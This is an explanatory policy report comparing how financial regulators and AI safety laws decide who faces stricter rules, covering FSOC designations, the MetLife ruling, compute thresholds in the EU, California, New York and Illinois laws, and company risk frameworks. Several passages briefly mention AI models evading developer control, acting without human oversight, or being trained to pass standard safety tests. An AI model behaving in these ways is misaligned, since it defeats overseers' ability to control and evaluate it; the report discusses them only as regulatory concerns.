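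Updating the threshold only every five years would put some banks under stricter rules temporarily, even if they grew no faster than the economy. If the economy and a bank with $90 billion in assets both grow by 5% a year in cash terms, the bank will cross a $100 billion threshold after a little over two years. At the first update, the threshold will rise to about $128 billion and the bank, now at about $115 billion, will fall below it again. The bank would have built a compliance department for less than three years of stricter rules. Annual updates would avoid this. Letting a bank stay in its old tier until it had been over the threshold for several years would too, but this would also give a fast-growing bank more time under lighter rules.

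Bowman has also questioned whether size alone should decide a bank's tier. She wants supervisors to treat more banks with a simple lending business as community banks even after they pass the current $10 billion asset threshold, and accepts that a bank's activities could justify moving it to a higher or lower tier. Considering activities would add a function-based element to the asset thresholds. This approach could have placed Silicon Valley Bank under stricter rules because of its uninsured deposits and long-term bonds, if supervisors had recognised the danger of that combination before depositors did.

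## Designating nonbank financial firms: the firm or the activity

The asset thresholds for bank holding companies don't cover insurers, finance companies or fund managers. In 2008 the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly collapsed because it had promised to cover other firms' losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt, much of it linked to mortgages. The United States government eventually committed up to $182 billion to rescue it, largely because its failure would have hurt the banks on the other side of those contracts.

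Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. Section 113 of the Act lets the Council place a nonbank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter rules. The Council's latest proposal, in the Federal Register (2026), restates the two legal grounds for doing so. The Council may act if either "material financial distress" at the firm or the size, nature or mix of the firm's activities could threaten the country's financial stability.

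Two-thirds of the Council's voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree to designate a firm. That takes seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. The firm can demand a hearing and sue in federal court, and the Council must reconsider each designation at least once a year.

Designation is a function-based trigger applied to one firm at a time. The statute sets no asset threshold for nonbanks. It lists ten factors for the Council to consider, such as the firm's debts, its ties to other large firms and how closely other agencies already regulate it, and leaves the Council to judge how the firm's distress would affect the financial system.

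### The screens of 2012

Thousands of firms could in principle face that judgement, so in April 2012 the Council issued guidance that first screened firms using quantitative thresholds. A firm received closer review if it had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one of five other thresholds.

| Further measure | Level | Danger it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| Credit default swaps that pay out if the firm defaults | $30 billion | Other firms have a large stake in its survival |
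| Derivative liabilities | $3.5 billion | Trading partners lose money if it fails |
| Total debt | $20 billion | Lenders lose money if it fails |
| Assets compared with equity | 15 to 1 | Small losses can wipe out the owners' capital |
| Debt due within a year, compared with assets | 10% | Lenders can quickly refuse to renew their loans |

A finance company with $55 billion in assets and $6 billion of debt due within a year would have advanced to further review, because its short-term debt was 10.9% of its assets. A company with $49 billion in assets would not have, even if it had borrowed twice as heavily. The Council kept the right to examine such a firm anyway, so the screens helped it sort firms but did not create a safe harbour.

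The Council then reviewed public and regulatory information about each remaining firm, and collected confidential data from those that still looked dangerous. It asked whether a firm's distress could spread through direct losses to creditors and trading partners, forced asset sales so fast that prices fell for everyone who owned similar assets, or the loss of a service that nobody else could quickly provide. The 2026 proposal also covers contagion, where people pull out of firms that resemble the one in trouble, as depositors did after Silicon Valley Bank failed.

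### Four designations and how each ended

The Council has designated four firms under this power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council*, and no firm has been under designation since 2018.

| Firm | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council withdrew it |
| General Electric Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council withdrew it |
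| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council withdrew it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court struck it down |

General Electric Capital, the industrial company's lending arm, is the clearest case of a firm becoming less risky after designation. It sold most of its lending businesses, cut its assets by more than half and greatly reduced its short-term borrowing. Its parent had other reasons to leave finance, including poor returns and pressure from shareholders, so the designation was not the only cause.

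AIG had also become smaller and less connected to other firms by the time the Council released it, although much of that change came before 2013. Prudential, by contrast, had grown. The Council released it mainly because new analysis found less danger that policyholders would withdraw their money quickly and force it to sell assets in a hurry.

The stricter rules were hardly tested. The Federal Reserve never finished the special capital rules for designated insurers, so there is very little evidence about whether they would have made an insurer safer.

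### Why MetLife won

MetLife, a life insurer with about $900 billion in assets, far exceeded the Council's screening thresholds. The Council voted nine to one to designate it, and the member appointed for his insurance expertise cast the dissenting vote. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the Council had acted arbitrarily.

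One of the three main grounds for the judge's ruling was that the Council had changed its policy without admitting it. In its 2012 guidance, the Council had promised to consider how vulnerable a firm was to distress, but with MetLife it assumed the distress and looked only at the consequences. The Council argued that the guidance had never required more than that, but the judge disagreed.

She also found that the Council had not shown how much damage would follow. It had added up other firms' exposure to MetLife without estimating how much they would lose, or which of them would get into trouble as a result. A bank that has lent an insurer $2 billion against good collateral, for instance, has an exposure of $2 billion but might lose almost nothing.

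The last ground was that the Council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. The judge relied on a Supreme Court decision from the previous year about power plant pollution, and held that the Council could not tell whether a designation did more good than harm if it ignored the costs.

The ruling was narrow. The judge rejected MetLife's claim that it was not the kind of company the law covers. She held that the Council had to assess MetLife's likelihood of distress because its own guidance called for it, without deciding that the statute required it. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January 2018, under a new administration, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

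Her point about unexplained changes affects every later version of the guidance. The Council describes its guidance as non-binding, but it accepts in the 2026 proposal that departing from it would require a reasoned explanation. Each analysis the Council promises to do gives a designated firm something else to challenge as badly done.

### The guidance of 2019, 2023 and 2026

The Council dropped the numerical screens in 2019 and said it would try to address risky activities before considering individual firms. In 2023 it stopped giving activities priority and let its response depend on the nature of each risk, arguing that this would help it address threats from any source. On 25 March 2026 it voted unanimously to propose restoring most of its 2019 approach, as The MortgagePoint's *Treasury Council Issues Proposed Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Designations* (2026) reported.

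| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Activities first | No fixed order | Activities first |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assessment of how likely distress is | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harm that counts as a "threat" | Severe damage to the economy | Substantial impairment of the financial system's ability to support the economy | Severe damage to the economy |
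| Chance to fix the problem first | Informal | Informal | "Off-ramp", normally 180 days |

The cost-benefit analysis would depend heavily on the likelihood of distress. Suppose a firm's failure would cost the economy $500 billion, and Federal Reserve supervision would halve the chance of it. If that chance is 1% a year, supervision is worth $2.5 billion a year (0.5% of $500 billion). If the chance is 0.1%, supervision is worth $250 million. If supervision costs $1 billion a year, the Council should designate the firm in the first case but not in the second. Large financial firms fail so rarely that an estimate of this chance could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

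The proposal addresses part of this problem. The Council would assess a firm's distress in a weak economy with the whole industry under strain, and would not have to find that failure was "reasonably likely". It could also use models such as CoVaR, which the Basel Committee refused to rely on when it designed its bank score. The Council still has no good way to estimate the costs of designation, because the Federal Reserve writes a firm's rules only after the Council has designated it. For a firm that behaves like a bank, the Council suggests using large banks' costs as a proxy.

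The estimate is still worth making, because a designation that costs a great deal and prevents little is a bad one, and a written estimate lets outsiders challenge the assumptions. But the proposal would let the Council act only if the estimate supported designation, so uncertainty would tend to favour the firm. The Basel score, by contrast, leaves out the chance of failure.

After a preliminary review, the Council would offer an off-ramp by identifying steps that the firm or its regulators could take to remove the danger, and would generally expect them to finish within 180 days. General Electric Capital made changes of this kind after designation, and getting them beforehand would clearly have been cheaper. The deadline suits steps a firm can take by itself, such as borrowing for longer terms. It suits new regulations less well, since an agency often needs more than six months to propose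 a rule, take comments and finish it, though the proposal allows for such procedures.

An off-ramp also works only if the firm believes that designation will otherwise follow, because a firm that doubts this has less reason to make expensive changes. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. The Council took about 17 months to go from its in-depth review of MetLife to the final vote. Adding 180 days would make that about 23 months, not counting any earlier attempt to deal with the activity. The proposal's paperwork estimate assumes that one company a year would have to supply information.

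The Council could still move faster in an emergency, because the guidance does not change the Council's statutory emergency powers. The guidance also acknowledges that the activities-based approach and the cost-benefit analysis might delay action against a threat that a designation would have handled better.

Another proposed change would have the Council treat obstacles to economic growth as a possible source of financial instability and consider whether existing regulation imposes "undue burdens". A severe recession can weaken banks and insurers, but under this approach the Council could also list a safety rule as a risk. The proposal gives no measure for deciding when a rule's harm to growth outweighs the protection it provides.

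The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) and urged the Senate to pass a related bill, the FSOC Improvement Act. Some of the funds' managers are large enough to have worried about designation themselves. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted that the Council had not designated a firm in more than a decade. For most of that time, the rules had made designation no harder than the proposal would, so the wording of the guidance can explain only part of the inactivity.

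No final version of the proposal appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 guidance remains in force. Comments closed on 14 May. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the Council's July meeting, members heard a summary of the comments and would keep working towards a final version. They approved a budget and minutes in September, but *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions no vote on the guidance.

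### The case for regulating the activity

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the proposal by saying that the Council should focus on risks from practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). Entity-based regulation attaches duties to a particular firm, while activity-based regulation attaches them to a practice, whoever carries it out.

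Fairness to competitors is one reason to prefer regulating the activity rather than the firm. A 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog recalls the complaint that undesignated companies could go on selling the same products without the extra costs. This could also shift risk to the undesignated companies. If two insurers sell the same annuity and only one has to hold more capital against it, customers may move to the cheaper insurer.

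Activity rules can also address a hazard spread across many firms. Money market funds, for example, invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw on demand. In September 2008, one fund lost money on debt from Lehman Brothers, the failed investment bank. Investors rushed to leave other funds too, and the Treasury had to guarantee the industry to stop the run. Designating the largest fund would have done nothing about the others, which had also promised investors withdrawals on demand.

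American mortgage lending has a similar structure. By 2022, nonbank companies handled payments on more than half of mortgage debt. Many rely on short-term credit that their lenders can withdraw, and they can all come under pressure at once if borrowers stop paying. A $50 billion screen would miss most of them, however large they are together.

The Council had already tried this approach with fund managers. After studying them as candidates for designation, it decided in 2014 to examine the industry's products and activities instead. A fund manager may look after trillions of dollars, but the money belongs to its clients, who bear the losses. The more plausible danger is that many funds sell the same assets at once, and stricter capital rules for one manager would not prevent that.

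### When the risk sits in one firm

The main practical objection is that the Council can't write most of the rules it might want. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Council's main rulemaking power is limited to designations. For an activity, section 120 of the Act lets the Council recommend stricter standards to the agency in charge, which can decline if it explains why in writing. If no agency is in charge, the Council can only report to Congress.

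In 2012, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not agree on reforms for the money market funds it regulates. That November the Council proposed recommendations under section 120, and in July 2014 the SEC adopted its own reforms. Pressure from the Council probably helped, but the reforms came nearly six years after the run.

The rules also let a fund suspend withdrawals if it ran low on assets that were easy to sell, which gave nervous investors a reason to leave before that happened. During the market turmoil of March 2020, investors again pulled out of many of the funds, and the Federal Reserve provided emergency lending. The SEC abolished the power to suspend withdrawals in 2023. Because an activity rule applies to every firm engaged in the activity, a flaw in the rule affects them all.

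The Council had even fewer options for mortgage companies, because no federal agency had general authority over their financial soundness. In 2024 it asked the states to strengthen their rules and Congress to provide new powers. Insurance would be similarly difficult because the states regulate it. The Council would have to persuade dozens of states' regulators or legislators to change how American life insurers handle withdrawals.

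Under the 2026 proposal, the Council could also notify an agency of a risk in writing and ask for a written plan, with a timetable, by a set date. This may help a little by making it harder for the agency to ignore the problem quietly, though it would not oblige the agency to solve it.

Some dangers also depend on one firm's particular combination of businesses. Many firms traded credit default swaps before 2008, but AIG had sold an enormous amount of protection without offsetting it, and had set aside little in case its customers demanded cash. Rules requiring everyone who trades such contracts to post collateral, which regulators have since introduced, would have helped a great deal. But regulators would still have needed to look at the whole firm to see that so much of the market's protection depended on AIG, and that AIG was taking further risks by lending out its securities.

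The Council has kept using entity-based designation where the case for it is obvious. Under a separate power, it has designated eight payment, clearing and settlement systems since 2012, and the Congressional Research Service reports that all eight remain designated. If a clearing house that stands between thousands of traders stops working, nobody else can take over by the next morning. An insurer's policyholders are less likely to be stranded in that way, which may be one reason the insurers' designations were much harder to defend.

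The two approaches are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Addressing activities first is reasonable when several firms share a practice and an agency has the power to regulate it. If either condition is missing, the Council loses time by starting with activities. The proposal allows designation if a risk "cannot be, or is not" adequately addressed through activities, but it sets no deadline for deciding that the attempt has failed.

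### Activity-based is not the same as function-based

Although the terms sound similar, a function-based trigger concerns how a regulator decides that something is dangerous enough to regulate, while activity-based regulation concerns who then has to comply. Both firm-based and activity-based regulation can use either a list-based or a function-based trigger.

| | Duty falls on a particular firm | Duty falls on anyone who does it |
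|---|---|---|
| **List or quantity** | Stricter rules for a bank holding company with $250 billion in assets | Duty to clear the classes of swap that the regulator has named |
| **Function** | Designation of a nonbank because its distress could damage the economy | A rule for any fund whose investors can withdraw faster than it can sell its assets (hypothetical) |

The top right cell contains rules that apply to an activity but define it with a list. American derivatives rules, for example, require most financial firms to put certain swaps through a clearing house, and a trader finds out whether a swap is covered by checking its features against the regulator's published classes. A new type of swap with the same dangers stays outside the rules until the regulator adds it, which is the usual weakness of a list. The select agent rules belong in the same cell because they bind anyone who possesses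 a named microbe.

The MetLife designation belongs in the bottom left because the Council applied a functional test and imposed the result on a single firm. If the Council had targeted an activity instead, it would still have faced the judge's question about how the damage would occur, because it would have had to explain what made the activity dangerous. The 2026 proposal runs into the same difficulty. It would delete "destabilizing activities" from the 2023 list of weaknesses in the financial system, on the ground that the phrase was unclear and circular. That criticism is fair, because calling an activity destabilising does not help an official recognise one.

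Proposals to regulate AI developers as entities involve the same two separate choices.

### How insurance supervisors gave up their list

International insurance supervisors have moved further away from designating individual firms than the Council has. In July 2013 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, named nine global systemically important insurers, including AIG, MetLife and Prudential Financial.

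The International Association of Insurance Supervisors had designed the scoring method behind the list. Size counted for only 5% of the score, against 20% in the bank score. Business outside traditional insurance, such as selling credit protection or guaranteeing investment returns, counted for the most, at 45%, and ties to other financial firms counted for 40%. The association reasoned that ordinary insurance seldom causes a panic. Unlike a bank depositor, who can withdraw money in minutes, a homeowner who hears a rumour about an insurer cannot cash in a fire policy.

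Even so, scoring each insurer separately could not measure the risk from many insurers acting alike. If fifty medium-sized life insurers all buy the same risky bonds and all sell them when the bonds are downgraded, they can push down prices as much as one very large insurer could. In November 2019 the association adopted the Holistic Framework, which took effect at the start of 2020. The Financial Stability Board suspended its list at the same time and ended the yearly naming of insurers in December 2022.

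Under the framework, supervisors apply measures across the sector on matters such as liquidity and recovery planning, and require more of insurers whose business creates more risk. The association collects data every year on about 60 of the largest insurers and on the sector as a whole. It also assesses whether countries have implemented the measures.

The association still uses size and foreign business to choose which insurers to monitor closely, and the Financial Stability Board can still say publicly that it considers a particular insurer systemically important. But the quantity thresholds now determine which insurers supply detailed data, and regulators rely mostly on sector-wide rules to make insurers safer. An error in the thresholds therefore does less harm than it did when they helped determine which insurers were put on a list and faced special capital requirements.

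The insurance supervisors could do this because their members already regulate insurers and can require changes from them. The Council has no such authority over most of the activities it monitors. The results of the insurers' framework are also hard to judge, because the extra capital planned for the nine listed insurers never took effect. There is therefore no period when the old system was fully in force to compare it with.

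## The triggers AI rules use now

The main AI safety laws use a training compute threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), to pick out models and companies for closer review. The laws differ on who must then judge what a model can do.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Who judges the model's capabilities | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | The company, then the European Commission | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
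| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million, for the fuller duties | The company | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million, for the fuller duties | The company | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | $500 million, for the fuller duties | The company, with outside audits of compliance | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

### Compute and revenue in the state laws

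California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts a training run intended to pass that figure. These developers must publish a short report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a safety framework.

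Revenue is a reasonable indication of whether a company can afford a safety department, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million. Legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns and also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill's scope, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). According to the Act's findings, models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future, and further legislation may then be needed.

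New York adopted the same thresholds only after amending its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An amendment that became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026) replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The compute threshold of 10²⁶ determines who counts as a frontier developer (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

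Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A version of the Senate bill from before final passage requires auditors to check whether the company has met its legal duties and followed sound internal controls, but not whether its safety thresholds are set at the right level (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

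The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would use the same compute figure and cover only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### Why lawmakers count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of using training compute as a trigger. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall fairly predictably as its developer trains it with more compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. Fewer errors tend to mean more capabilities, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or they behave in ways their developers did not intend. People also rely more on capable models, so failures matter more.

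Compute also has practical advantages as a trigger. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Cloud providers could confirm how much compute a customer used without learning the details of the model. Cutting compute to escape the rules generally produces a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts most small companies.

In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A training run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips a week, and one of 10²⁶ would take about 530,000. Real runs need more, because chips seldom work at full speed.

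The European Commission's *Recital 111* explains that the EU's count includes computing used to generate artificial training data and to refine a model after its main training run. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for the main run, 1 × 10²⁴ for refinement and 2 × 10²⁴ for artificial data. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the European threshold. Leaving out the artificial data would reduce it to 9 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold. California's law explicitly counts refinement but does not mention artificial data.

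Heim and Koessler would count only the computing used in the main training run. They argued that refinement usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, and that remeasuring the total after every change would be impractical. Their argument is weaker now because companies have since come to use much more computing for reinforcement learning, a form of refinement in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The lawmakers' broader count now looks better, even though it is harder to audit.

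Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for risk. They recommend using it as an initial filter that prompts notification and testing, then using the test results to decide which precautions a model needs. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher whose 2024 critique they discuss, doubted that compute tracks risk well and warned that thresholds would soon be obsolete. Many false alarms are acceptable in a filter, since a company can test a harmless model and move on. But a filter misses dangerous models below the threshold. Hooker's objection is therefore more damaging to the American state laws than to the EU's rules, because only the EU has another way to cover such models.

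### The European presumption

The EU's trigger is function-based. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the stricter "systemic risk" category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act's recitals define as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

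Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the stricter category.

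The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientific experts, but it must show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the training data, the compute and the kinds of input and output, as Prighter's *Annex XIII* shows. The number of users also counts. In its published answers about AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. After six months, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation.

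A company whose model is just over 10²⁵ FLOP must show that the model is safe enough to leave out, while the burden is on the Commission to designate a model just under that figure. Designation still lets the EU cover models that the threshold misses without new legislation. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure, or add benchmarks, through a delegated act. No California official has that power. An early version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust who counts as a covered developer, but legislators removed that provision. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature will decide whether to make them.

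The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered safety, security and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, so it need not rely entirely on a company's account of what the model can do.

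The EU also applies a threshold based on users, under a different law. The Digital Services Act reserves its strictest supervision for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the act. OpenAI had reported about 159 million such users for ChatGPT's search function, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*. User numbers are a better proxy than compute for harms that grow with an audience, such as the spread of illegal content, but a model with very few users could still help one of them build a weapon.

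### How a fixed compute threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today will need 10²⁵ / gᵗ after t years. The table shows the result for two possible rates.

| Years later | Efficiency improves 3-fold a year | Efficiency improves 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
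| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

In the A100 example, a job that needs 53,000 chips for a week would need about 5,900 after two years at the slower rate, or about 1,500 at the faster one. A developer could then reach a capability that once took enough compute to trigger the EU presumption while using a small fraction of the threshold. The two estimates differ by a factor of four, so a regulator who wanted to lower the threshold on a schedule would have to guess how far.

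Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, if the leading model uses 10²⁵ operations now, the leading model in two years will use about 1.6 × 10²⁶, and a new model at 10²⁵ will have a sixteenth of the leader's compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

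A fixed threshold can therefore become too strict and too lax at once. The EU compares models with the most advanced ones available, so a 10²⁵ threshold will increasingly cover models that are well behind. California is concerned with specific harms, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon. A model skilled enough to do this remains just as dangerous when better models appear, and the same threshold will miss more and more models with that skill. Heim and Koessler accept that it is not obvious which way a threshold should move. Raising it saves effort on models that have turned out to be harmless, while lowering it brings in developers with less money to spend on compliance.

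Compute can also rank individual models in the wrong order. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI does not publish the figures. It had concentrated on refining a smaller model, which gave better returns at the time. A company can therefore make a large advance while using less training compute, the measure used in the law. This doesn't mean that scale has stopped mattering, as Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again.

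### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

Testing a model for dangerous abilities avoids this problem, and American state law leaves companies to decide what to test for. California requires large developers to describe how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. It defines that risk as a foreseeable and material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

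The wording leaves gaps. If criminals used a model in 10,000 unrelated frauds costing $200,000 each, the losses would reach $2 billion, but no single incident would come close to the threshold. A cyberattack that a person directed closely at every step would also appear to fall outside the definition, however much the model helped. The statute does not require companies to cover such cases in their own frameworks, though they can choose to.

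OpenAI's framework, for example, has High and Critical levels. In the April 2025 version, a model could qualify as Critical for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. High models needed safeguards before release, and Critical models also needed them during development.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, was at the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities.

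The August announcement reversed the usual burden of proof. If evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has reached a threshold, a company that waits for proof will carry on as before, while one that acts unless it can rule the danger out will tighten its controls at once. OpenAI took the second approach for about three and a half weeks before reaching a firm conclusion. This approach makes the exact standard of proof as important as the definition of the danger, and it is sensible because tests take time and employees may already be using the model.

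Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 5.5 model, launched in September 2026, reaches CB-1 but not CB-2.

A compute count could not have produced that result, since it doesn't show which dangers a model poses. But the finding on CB-2 is harder to establish than the one on CB-1. Evaluators can check a model's advice on a known weapon against what specialists already know, but they have no finished example of a novel weapon to use for comparison. A model's failure to show an ability in a test is also weaker evidence than success, because the evaluators may not have found the best way to use the model.

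In both cases the company set the threshold and announced whether its own product had crossed it. OpenAI's decision to restrict a valuable new model suggests that such thresholds can constrain a company even when the result is inconvenient. Outsiders have more trouble judging a company's decision that a model falls short of the threshold. California's law helps a little, because it requires large developers to comply with their frameworks and prohibits materially misleading statements about them. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no minimum standard that would stop a company from raising a threshold shortly before a model reached it.

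### Regulating the developer instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), technology policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan instead proposed attaching the main duties to large AI developers as companies. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion as their illustrative figure.

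Compute thresholds can become misleading as companies need less compute for each model. A company may still spend heavily on research, so its research budget can remain a useful sign of how advanced its work is. Counts of training operations also leave out the large amount of computing that some recent models use to answer a question.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that much of the risk depends on how a company behaves. Its security determines whether someone can steal a model, and its managers decide how far employees may rely on an unreleased one. A duty to protect whistleblowers also makes more sense for a company than for one of its models.

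The state laws already combine a compute threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company. Three hypothetical developers, all selling in Europe and the three states, show where the approaches differ.

| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | EU presumption | State laws | $1 billion spending trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with an efficient model | 8 × 10²⁵ | $5 billion | $3 billion | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
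| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $20 million | $1.5 billion | Covered | Basic duties only | Covered |
| Small laboratory with a new method | 8 × 10²⁴ | $30 million | $50 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A spending trigger covers the start-up, which the state laws treat as small because investors, not customers, fund its research. It also keeps the efficient company under supervision. It misses the small laboratory, which only the EU could reach, by designating its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is most convincing if dangerous capabilities appear first at the companies that spend the most. It becomes less convincing as improving efficiency lets others reproduce those capabilities cheaply, although by then the leading companies may have learned which ones are dangerous.

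Spending is also hard to check. A private company may not publish its accounts, and it could classify research as ordinary product development or divide the work among related firms. California adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, and a spending trigger would similarly need to include their spending.

Anthropic has adopted much of this approach in a draft federal bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework behind the bill covers companies that train very large models and either make more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold would cover the start-up in the table. Anthropic has an interest in where these thresholds are set, but they would cover Anthropic too.

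The bill would use a function-based trigger for its strongest remedy. The Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge to halt a model if officials could foresee it soon causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A company's size would determine whether it had to submit to testing and outside review, but the government would need evidence about a particular model to have it halted.

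## What carries over to AI triggers and what does not

The 2023 study of the select agent program by Anderson-Samways and Acharya is the fullest comparison of any of these regimes with AI. They reviewed published research and interviewed three former CDC officials, all trained microbiologists who had worked as inspectors. One had since become a senior official at a laboratory that the program inspects.

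They concluded that the program handles known pathogens well and engineered ones badly, and that an AI regulator should therefore combine fixed checks with case-by-case risk assessment. Fixed checks suit dangers that experts already understand and let inspectors quickly set aside plainly harmless systems, while risk assessment is for everything else. Their preferred model is Canada, where the short list of security-sensitive agents accounts for only 0.2% of regulated laboratory work and a broader licensing law covers the rest.

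The study draws several other lessons for AI. Governments could license the development of the riskiest models as well as their release, because someone can steal a model before its developer sells it. Governments could use their own inspectors if those inspectors had regular training and outside advice, though AI companies' high salaries would make hiring them hard. Regulators should keep standard tests secret and change them often, or developers could train models to pass them. They could also adapt the yellow flag from DNA screening by recording the behaviours and training methods that preceded a dangerous ability in earlier models. Where nobody can assess a risk reliably, Anderson-Samways and Acharya suggest slowing or pausing development.

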